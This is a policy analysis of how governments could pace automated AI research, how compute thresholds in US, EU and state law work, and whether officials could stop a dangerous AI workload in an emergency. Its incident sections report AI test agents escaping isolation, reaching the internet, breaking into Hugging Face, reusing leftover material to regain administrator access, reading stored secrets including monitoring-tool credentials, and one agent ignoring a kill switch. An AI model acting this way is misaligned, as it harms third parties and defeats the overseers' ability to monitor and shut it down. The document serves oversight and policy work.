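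The Institute for Progress proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated research could be severely dangerous and at what point. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to safety research, to defenses against AI misuse, or to spreading existing AI more widely. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, would draft guidelines with the companies in advance. The institute isn't asking anyone to commit to them yet, and it thinks AI could continue to improve much faster than today under this kind of pacing.

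The Institute has five criteria for any measure taken now. The measure should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worthwhile even if automated research proves harmless. It also should not penalize cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

The minimum shares are hard to misuse, but they restrict all capability research, including work that poses no serious danger. A risk ceiling is better targeted but easier to misuse. The nine-month rule comes closest to what the Institute wants, because it applies only to automated research and imposes little burden if that research doesn't accelerate progress.

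### Can publication separate safety from capability research?

The Institute's plan and the minimum shares both require someone to move compute towards safety research, and therefore to know which experiments count as safety research. The same experiment can often make a model both easier to control and more useful, and a company understands its own experiments much better than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code, so that auditors could check for publication instead of classifying each experiment. The group argues that a company would have little reason to hide capability research in its safety budget, since it would pay for the compute and its rivals would get the benefits.

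The argument about cost is weaker than it looks, because a company has to spend this quarter of its compute on published work whatever it studies, so a capability experiment costs it no more than a safety experiment. It might still choose the capability experiment if the result improved its products, even though competitors could use the result too. Publication deters a company in the lead more than one trying to catch up, because the leader would be giving away its advantage.

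The delay depends heavily on how much capability progress comes out of the safety budget. The AI Futures Project assumes that this progress would be equivalent to another 5 percent of the company's compute, or a fifth of the safety share. The table shows the one-off delay under different assumptions for the company with 1 million H100-equivalents, if effective compute otherwise grows 15-fold a year.

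| Part of safety compute that advances capabilities | Effective capability compute (H100-equivalents) | Reduction from 450,000 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 9-fold | 10 months |
| One fifth | 100,000 | 4.5-fold | 7 months |
| Half | 175,000 | 2.6-fold | 4 months |
| All | 300,000 | 1.5-fold | 2 months |

Full publication could also make the safety research worse. Companies wouldn't want to run experiments on their best systems if that meant revealing how they had built them, so researchers might study less relevant ones. The group would allow exceptions for code that exposes a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more exceptions. But auditors would have to check that these exceptions didn't conceal capability progress, so they would still have to make some of the judgments that publication was supposed to avoid.

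Chinese developers could also read the published results, a serious drawback for a domestic slowdown, which can last only as long as the American lead. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish more about the science of AI voluntarily, but it opposes a legal requirement and thinks some cutting-edge breakthroughs may be less suited to disclosure. In another arrangement, which the AI Futures Project considers competitive with its own, auditors verify that the work is safety research and estimate how much it would improve the company's models. This would keep the results private, but it relies on the expertise that the group doubts regulators have.

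The group would test publication on a small scale first, with a minimum safety share of perhaps 5 percent. For the company in the example, that is 50,000 H100-equivalents, as much as it already uses for safety. Even if all of it went to capability research, the company's compute for that work would grow by only about a ninth. The government would raise the minimum towards 25 percent only if the published results showed plenty of progress on safety and little on capabilities.

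## What have compute thresholds in law achieved since 2023?

Governments have used compute thresholds mainly to decide which AI developers must take extra precautions. Of the six measures in the table, three have taken effect, two will take effect on January 1, 2027, and one was vetoed.

| Measure | Threshold | Main duty | In force | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for mainly biological data); clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Late 2023 | Revocation in January 2025 |
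| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | First information requests in August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training cost | Be able to shut a model down fully before training it | Never | Veto in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety frameworks and model reports; report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | First public summary of incidents due from January 2027 |
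| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | Amendment in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Not yet in force |

### The federal order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used its compute thresholds to collect information. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the government about planned and ongoing training runs, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected both. They also had to report what happened when testers tried to make the model misbehave. The thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions.

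The order also covered hardware. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center had to report its location and total computing power. About 50,000 H100s reach that speed with 8-bit numbers. Running at a third of that speed, they would take 35 days to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the order's threshold for reporting a model.

A register of such clusters would have been short, with about 320 entries if all 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 had been in clusters of exactly that size. None of the state laws that followed includes a similar duty.

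President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. xAI's Grok-3, released a month later, is the first model in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) with an estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. The order therefore never applied to a released model that Epoch AI knew to be above the threshold, though companies may have reported planned training runs before it was revoked.

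Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, is meant to speed up AI innovation and improve security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It provides for government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before developers share them with other trusted partners. But according to the text in the Federal Register, nothing in the section on this access authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

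### The EU's lower threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

Developers of these models must test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that releasing a model under an open license doesn't remove these duties, and that models already on the market when the duties began get a transition period.

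The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission sent its first formal information requests that same month. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to August 29, and *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to August 24. According to Mondaq, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published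 detailed summaries of their training data.

Only the safety requests depend much on the compute threshold, because the duty to summarize training data applies to general-purpose models above and below it. The EU could have carried out some of its most visible enforcement without any threshold for systemic risk.

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. Both had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests without anyone planning it. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, and Arab 48 points out that a request doesn't by itself establish a violation. The Commission is also building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so that it doesn't have to rely on what companies tell it.

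### From SB 1047 to the current state laws

California's legislature tried something stricter in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, according to the text in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly before they started training such a model. An analysis by the California State Assembly stressed that this requirement applied only to models under the developer's control, so developers would not have had to build a shutdown switch into models that other people could download.

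California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, then signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains no shutdown requirement and gives the state no power to stop a model. All developers above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of models.

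That last duty matters for automated AI research because a company could speed up its research a great deal with a model it never released. A law that applied only when a model went on sale wouldn't cover this. But California's officials receive only a summary of the company's own assessment and can't order the company to use the model less.

New York's RAISE Act became weaker before it took effect. The original bill would have banned developers from releasing a model they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The governor signed a replacement text on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and it contains no such ban.

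The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a license, but the statement covers the company's name, offices, owners and contacts, not evidence that the model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, so a company that ignored the requirement for a year would owe $365,000 under this clause, less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue that qualifies it as a large developer.

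Illinois copied most of this and added a requirement for outside audits. The governor signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the company, which must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings.

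The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. The audit addresses this, since the auditor checks whether a company follows its framework and the law's disclosure rules, but a company with a weak framework could still pass.

The federal government may also discourage states from going further. Executive Order 14365 (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, vLex) requires federal agencies to assess whether they can withhold some grants from states whose AI laws conflict with the administration's policy, or require those states not to enforce those laws.

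### Reports, company conduct and releases

Much of the reporting under these laws is confidential. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government but did not require the reports to be published. California exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from its public records law. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregated information on incidents, but this won't show whether a particular company reported properly. Equivalent reports are due to begin in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois.

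California's incident reports would leave out some serious events even if every reportable incident were reported. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test, the event might not meet any part of the definition, although regulators would presumably want to know about it.

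Published documents are easier to find, but they are weaker evidence of the laws' effect than their number suggests, because many companies already had voluntary safety policies. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers published such frameworks before it required them, but complained that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

The state laws could influence companies far beyond those states, because they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. There is also some evidence that companies are adapting to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the voluntary code of practice for demonstrating compliance. Signing is a response to the regulation,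 but it doesn't show that a company trained or tested a model differently.

In California, the main change may be that large developers now face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own published frameworks. If a company has promised to stop work on a model when it finds a certain hazardous capability, that promise is no longer purely voluntary. The company can still change the promise without the state's approval, but SB 53 requires it to publish the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days.

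It is hard to tell from outside whether the laws have delayed any releases, because SB 53 doesn't require a company to announce that it has held back a model to finish its tests or paperwork. Official orders to stop a release are easier to check for, because only the EU's law gives regulators that kind of power. A Commission spokesman said on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

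### Why thresholds misfire

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. In a 2025 report, Epoch AI's median projection was about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. Epoch projected the size of the largest run from trends in investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many developers keep up.

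| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, start of 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

These counts leave out unannounced models and treat versions built on the same initial training run as one. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once because R1 is V3 with further training. The state laws require a separate report for each substantially modified version, so regulators could receive considerably more reports than the number of models in the table.

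Nobody outside the companies can easily tell whether the projection is on track. After Illinois passed its law, Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models exceeded the threshold, but developers have published little about training compute since early 2025. This also makes enforcement harder, because a regulator without access to a company's records has to trust the company about whether the law covers its model.

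Lawmakers could raise the threshold to keep up with the frontier. They would have to raise it tenfold about every 17 months at Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of 5-fold a year. California's Department of Technology will review the definitions each year from 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature.

Raising the threshold would worsen another problem, which is that capable models can fall below it as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2025 takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, barely above the EU's threshold and a ninth of the American one. A fixed threshold can therefore miss new models that are as capable as those it was written for, even as it covers a growing number of ordinary models.

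Training compute also doesn't always rise with capability. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's earlier and weaker model. Developers now use a growing share of their training compute after the initial run, especially on reinforcement learning, and this can improve a model more than using the same compute for a larger initial run.

The state laws partly allow for this by adding up the compute from all stages. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for initial training and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is above the 10²⁶ threshold, so the model is covered, which it would not be if only the initial run counted. But the model passes the threshold four fifths of the way through reinforcement learning, when staff may already be using earlier versions. SB 53 also covers developers who intend to use that much compute, so the duties apply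 from the start if the developer planned the whole program in advance. A developer who decides later to extend the training may not have expected to be covered.

Even the cumulative total excludes the compute used to run a finished model, although letting a model work longer on a problem can produce better results. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, SB 53's definition doesn't clearly count the larger model's training compute toward the total. The state laws also apply only to models trained on broad data for general use, so they don't cover a specialized biological model of any size. Executive Order 14110 had covered such models by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

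### Thresholds as a first filter

The best argument for thresholds is that regulators need some way to decide which models to examine before they know what those models can do. A developer can estimate a training run's FLOP before starting it, but can test for dangerous capabilities only once the model exists. SB 53 reflects this by requiring officials, in future reviews, to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the rule is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify whether a developer is covered. Compute does well on the first two criteria, and would do better on the third if developers had to disclose how much they used.

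Compute is also a reasonable guide to capability when the differences are large. Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute generally do better on benchmarks. The GPT-5 comparison is a good reason not to rank two leading models by compute, but a much weaker objection to exempting a university project that uses a thousandth as much.

The accuracy a threshold needs depends on what happens to the models above it. If developers only have to file a report, a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold loses some staff time. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger worry, because regulators may never examine it. California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The EU can designate models below its threshold, which addresses the same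 problem if someone notices the model.

State lawmakers have also moved from testing a model's training cost to testing its developer's revenue. SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill both used a training cost of $100 million, and RAISE also applied a test to a company's total spending on compute for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). All three current state laws combine 10²⁶ operations with $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. Revenue is easier to check than the cost of a training run, and a company usually knows it before it has to comply.

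The revenue test also makes Epoch AI's projection less troubling for regulators. The two hundred models might come from a few dozen companies, and a single framework can cover everything a company builds. Smaller developers avoid the most expensive duties.

But a developer's revenue shows whether it can afford to comply, and is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a model with far more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have no product to sell. Under SB 53 it would have to publish a basic report when it released the model and report critical incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. It also couldn't be fined under the law's penalty clause for neglecting the duties it did have, because that clause applies only to large developers. And because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a fast-growing company could stay in the lighter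 category for months after passing $500 million.

### Could a threshold trigger a halt?

None of these thresholds would work as the danger sign that triggers a conditional halt. A halt is far more disruptive than a reporting requirement, so false alarms matter much more, and 10²⁶ FLOP is no longer unusual for a leading company. Running at a third of peak speed, all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform that many operations in about a day. A government that stopped every run above the threshold would be imposing a general ban on frontier training. It might want such a ban for other reasons, but crossing the threshold wouldn't show that anything dangerous had happened.

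A much higher threshold could limit how fast developers scale up by stopping them before a run larger than any previous one, which is closer to the idea behind treaty limits on training. Such a threshold would still miss advances from better algorithms, and developers would have an incentive to split their compute among several models or shift it to inference.

Compute thresholds would be more useful in a system with two steps. Crossing the threshold would oblige a developer to let outsiders test its model during training, and a dangerous result would trigger a halt. The EU has much of the first step, since the Commission can evaluate models and is building its own facilities to do so. The state laws have very little of it. They require companies to describe how they use outside evaluators, but neither an evaluator who finds a dangerous capability nor the state agency that receives the report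 has the authority to stop the work.

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down. The nearest substitute in current American law is California's penalty for developers that break their own published frameworks. The penalty could support a halt if a company had committed to a clear stopping point, but the company chooses that point and can move it. A $1 million fine is also small compared with the value of a frontier model, and equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

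The EU has the strongest powers of any of these governments, and a dangerous test result could plausibly lead it to restrict a model. But an American company that had to withdraw a model from the European market could still train the model's successor in an American data center and use the withdrawn model for AI research.

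## Could a government stop a dangerous AI workload in an emergency?

An AI workload is a computing job, such as a training run or a group of agents working on a task. To stop one, a government has to learn of the danger, identify the workload and the data centers running it, find legal authority, reach an operator who can act, stop the job, confirm that it has stopped, and keep anyone from restarting it from copies. In an emergency, it may have only days or hours to do all of this.

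Two events in the summer of 2026 tested different parts of this sequence. In June, the US Commerce Department got Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, within hours. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until nine days later.

The table lists the main tools that three governments have for each step. Lawmakers designed most of them for other purposes.

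| Step | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of the danger | Incident reports under state laws; tips from companies | Incident reports under the AI Act | Reports of serious cybersecurity incidents, mostly within 4 hours |
| Identify the workload | Ask the developer or cloud company | Ask the developer, or evaluate the model | Ask the developer or cloud company |
| Find legal authority | Export, emergency and defense-production laws | Power over a model's access to the market | Power to suspend public AI services and restrict networks |
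| Reach an operator | Easy for most leading developers | Often only through an American company | Easy at home, hard for chips rented abroad |
| Stop the job | Order the company to act | Fine the company if it refuses | Order the company to act |
| Confirm the stop | Voluntary access for CAISI | Access to the model and its source code | Inspections of network operators |
| Prevent a restart | Seize servers with a warrant | Recall the model | Order networks to block downloads |

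### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to communicate and to reach the internet. They looked for answers to the test and got into Hugging Face's internal systems between July 11 and 13.

OpenAI had warnings. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the later incidents didn't grasp the messages' significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the right evaluation, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a shared software service.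 According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The agents reached the internet again a day later.

Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. It did not start stopping the evaluations until July 19, after another alert, and on July 20 it matched credentials its agents had collected to ones stolen from Hugging Face. Hugging Face had therefore ended the intrusion six days before the alert that led OpenAI to the cause.

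A government that relied on OpenAI to report the incident couldn't have learned the cause before July 20, because OpenAI didn't know it before then. California allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Shorter deadlines would have helped little, because they start when somebody recognizes an incident, and the staff who saw the June 27 alert thought they were looking at a test that could safely continue. An outside auditor with access to the alerts might have questioned that judgment, but no law in the three jurisdictions clearly provides for such an auditor.

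Identifying the workload was much easier, at least for OpenAI, which traced the June alert to a particular evaluation. No American agency keeps a list that would let it do the same. Under the reporting rule that President Trump revoked, officials would have learned where large clusters were, but not which jobs they were running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for hidden data centers, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run across many sites. Officials would have to set up such tracking years before an emergency.

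### How the government stopped Fable 5

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to end all access by foreign nationals, including its own employees, to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

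The government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers began regaining access on July 1, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had added a new filter, which also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

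This is good evidence that the US government can quickly take a public AI product off the market if the company cooperates. It is much weaker evidence that the government could stop a dangerous workload. As Anthropic described it, the order didn't prevent American employees from using the models inside the company, or require Anthropic to halt training or delete the weights. If the danger had come from agents running on Anthropic's own servers, the company could have left them running and still fully complied with the order.

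The legal basis was also shaky. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a company that it needs a license for certain exports and takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. The Commerce Department had used such notices fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

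Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation on exports for military-intelligence purposes in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order, however, covered foreigners of every nationality and named no such purpose. The other provision lets agencies place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Neither establishes that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the rules, an export to a foreigner in the United States requires a "release" of technology, and a customer who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

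The government's best reply is that users can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and considers the legal framework at least plausible, because a model's answers could themselves be controlled information, for example if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. But he also points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which it found necessary because the law had not traditionally covered such use.

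A company challenged the directive in court on June 23, and the controls ended a week later. In an emergency, a legally doubtful order can still work if the company obeys first and contests it afterwards. A company might not obey if it expected to win in court or thought a few more days of running its model were worth a penalty.

### Powers that nobody has tried on a running model

The Defense Production Act may offer a broader power. Section 101 lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary to promote the national defense, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Commerce Department regulations under the act say that an allocation order can prohibit the use of particular facilities. Read plainly, this could include ordering a data center to stop running a model. But Congress wrote the act mainly to get factories to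 make things, and no president is known to have used it to shut down an AI system. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so they might not be in force when an emergency comes.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, is a worse fit. It requires a threat "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States, and it mainly reaches dealings in which a foreigner has an interest. An American company's model running out of control in an American data center would not obviously qualify. The act also protects the exchange of informational materials, which arguably include a model and its answers, according to the Harvard Law Review. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. That might cut a data center off from the internet,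 but the chips inside could keep working.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission restrict or recall a model, but lawmakers designed this power with products in mind. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the power may not cover a prototype like the one that drove the Hugging Face attack. Even for a released model, the Commission would usually have to send its order to an American company using chips in the United States.

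China's rules have a similar gap. Its 2023 measures on generative AI allow regulators to suspend a service, but they exempt developers that don't offer one to the public in mainland China. The Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council approve temporary limits on network traffic in a particular area during a major public-security incident. Officials may well be able to get a domestic company to stop without citing either law, but they have much less control over the many chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

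All these governments therefore have clearer authority over AI products than over models that companies use internally. That is unfortunate, because companies test their newest models internally first, sometimes with safeguards off.

### Confirming the stop and finding the copies

OpenAI's experience after July 20 shows that the last two steps are hard even for a company investigating its own network. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of models and locked away its weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the main model and others derived from it. On July 29, it found another saved version of a model from the same family and shut that down too.

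A government order to a company's staff may also achieve very little if agents control the systems that the staff use to watch and stop them. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 secrets stored on the company's systems, including credentials from its own security monitoring tool. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* mentions an OpenAI agent that someone had to stop manually after it did not respond to a kill switch, but gives too few details to judge how serious this was.

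Governments would mostly have to take the company's word that it had found every copy of the model. The EU can demand access to a model and its source code, which would help officials understand what the model can do, but not whether another copy is running. CAISI's access depends on companies' cooperation. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to monitor every running copy of a model, and suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data center and monitoring that data center closely. These measures have to be in place before the emergency because they can't recover weights that have already leaked.

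If copies had spread to other people's computers, American law enforcement would have some relevant experience. In 2021 a federal court allowed the FBI to remove malicious code from hundreds of hacked email servers without first notifying their owners. That code did not actively evade removal, as an AI might. But a frontier model needs far more powerful hardware than an email server, which limits where copies can run and is one reason a record of chips would be useful at this stage too.

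### Company, cloud, power or chip

A government could intervene at four points. The table gives rough judgments of how fast each intervention would be if officials already knew what to stop.

| Where to stop it | Likely speed | Collateral harm | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes to hours if staff cooperate and still have control | Low: one job or model | Moderate: officials can single out a company they dislike |
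| Cloud company | Minutes to hours | Moderate: everything the customer runs there | Moderate to high: the same power works against any customer |
| Power supply | Minutes to days, depending on backup power | High: everyone using the data center | Lower: hard to aim precisely or use in secret |
| Switch in the chip | Seconds in principle, but not yet available | Low to very high, depending on the design | High: one official could stop many chips remotely |

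A government should go to the developer first, because its staff can identify the dangerous job. If the developer refused to act or had lost control of its own systems, the best backup would be the cloud company that rents it chips. OpenAI and Anthropic could both be cut off this way. This option is weaker for Google and Meta, which own their chips and would be shutting down their own data centers.

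Cutting the power seems the most dependable method, but large data centers have batteries and generators, and an abrupt shutdown would disrupt every other customer in the building. Texas's pause on grid approvals for data centers in August 2026 delayed connections for planned sites but didn't disconnect sites already drawing power, so it isn't evidence that a state can do this. Being able to delay a permit also doesn't give officials a way to identify or stop a computing job. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, comes closer because it lets the grid operator tell large new users to reduce their demand during a power emergency, but a data center can comply by switching to its generators and keep its chips running.

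Switches in chips raise the hardest questions about abuse. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together, would eventually let either country halt the chips in any data center, and would use cruder switches until the technology is ready. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan by comparing it to the rules for addictive medicines, under which factories, buyers and storage sites register and submit to inspections, and most people never notice. The comparison is a good argument for keeping a record of large clusters, which would make the second step of an emergency stop much faster. It is a weaker defense of the switch, because inspecting pharmacies doesn't give anyone the power to close them all at once. The essay itself warns that a government might adopt the parts of the plan that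 concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it.

The Fable case is a reason to take the risk of abuse seriously. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Just Security notes that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. The government at least had to send a letter, which the company could publicize and others could challenge in court. With a switch in the chips, it could have acted before giving an explanation, or without giving one.

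### Preparing in advance

Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day, about nine hours of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. That would deter companies far more than the one-time fines in current state laws. The bill was still in committee as of November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

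But the bill would not have applied to the attack that prompted it. It covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, but the attack began in a test of an unreleased model. It also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a newly released model would be exempt at first, however capable it was. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is longer than the roughly three days the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems.

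TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the events that could trigger an order, including loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Loss of control is the more useful trigger because the government wouldn't have to wait for people to die, but it is also harder to define. OpenAI's staff looked at an early stage of such an event in June and saw no need to intervene.

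Anthropic is circulating a draft bill with more protection against abuse. An independent evaluator who found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge before suspending the model's development, deployment or internal use, and no other agency could suspend them, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for the government to punish a company for political reasons. But agents working as fast as OpenAI's did in July could finish an attack before the evaluator's 72 hours were up.

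Congress could let an official order a stop that would lapse after, say, three days unless a court renewed it. This would keep most of the speed of acting without a judge, while still requiring one for longer stops. The power would have to cover internal models and bind cloud companies as well as developers. A wrong decision would then interrupt a company's work on one model for a few days, much less than the 19 days Anthropic's customers waited for Fable.

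Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure in all these proposals. The government could test it with drills, in which an official picks a harmless workload without warning the operators, then times how long the developer and its cloud company take to trace it, stop it and account for every copy. The benchmark to beat is OpenAI's response in July, which took about a day from the alert to blocking the evaluation, and ten days to the last known copy.

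## How could rival states check limits on AI through chips and data centers?

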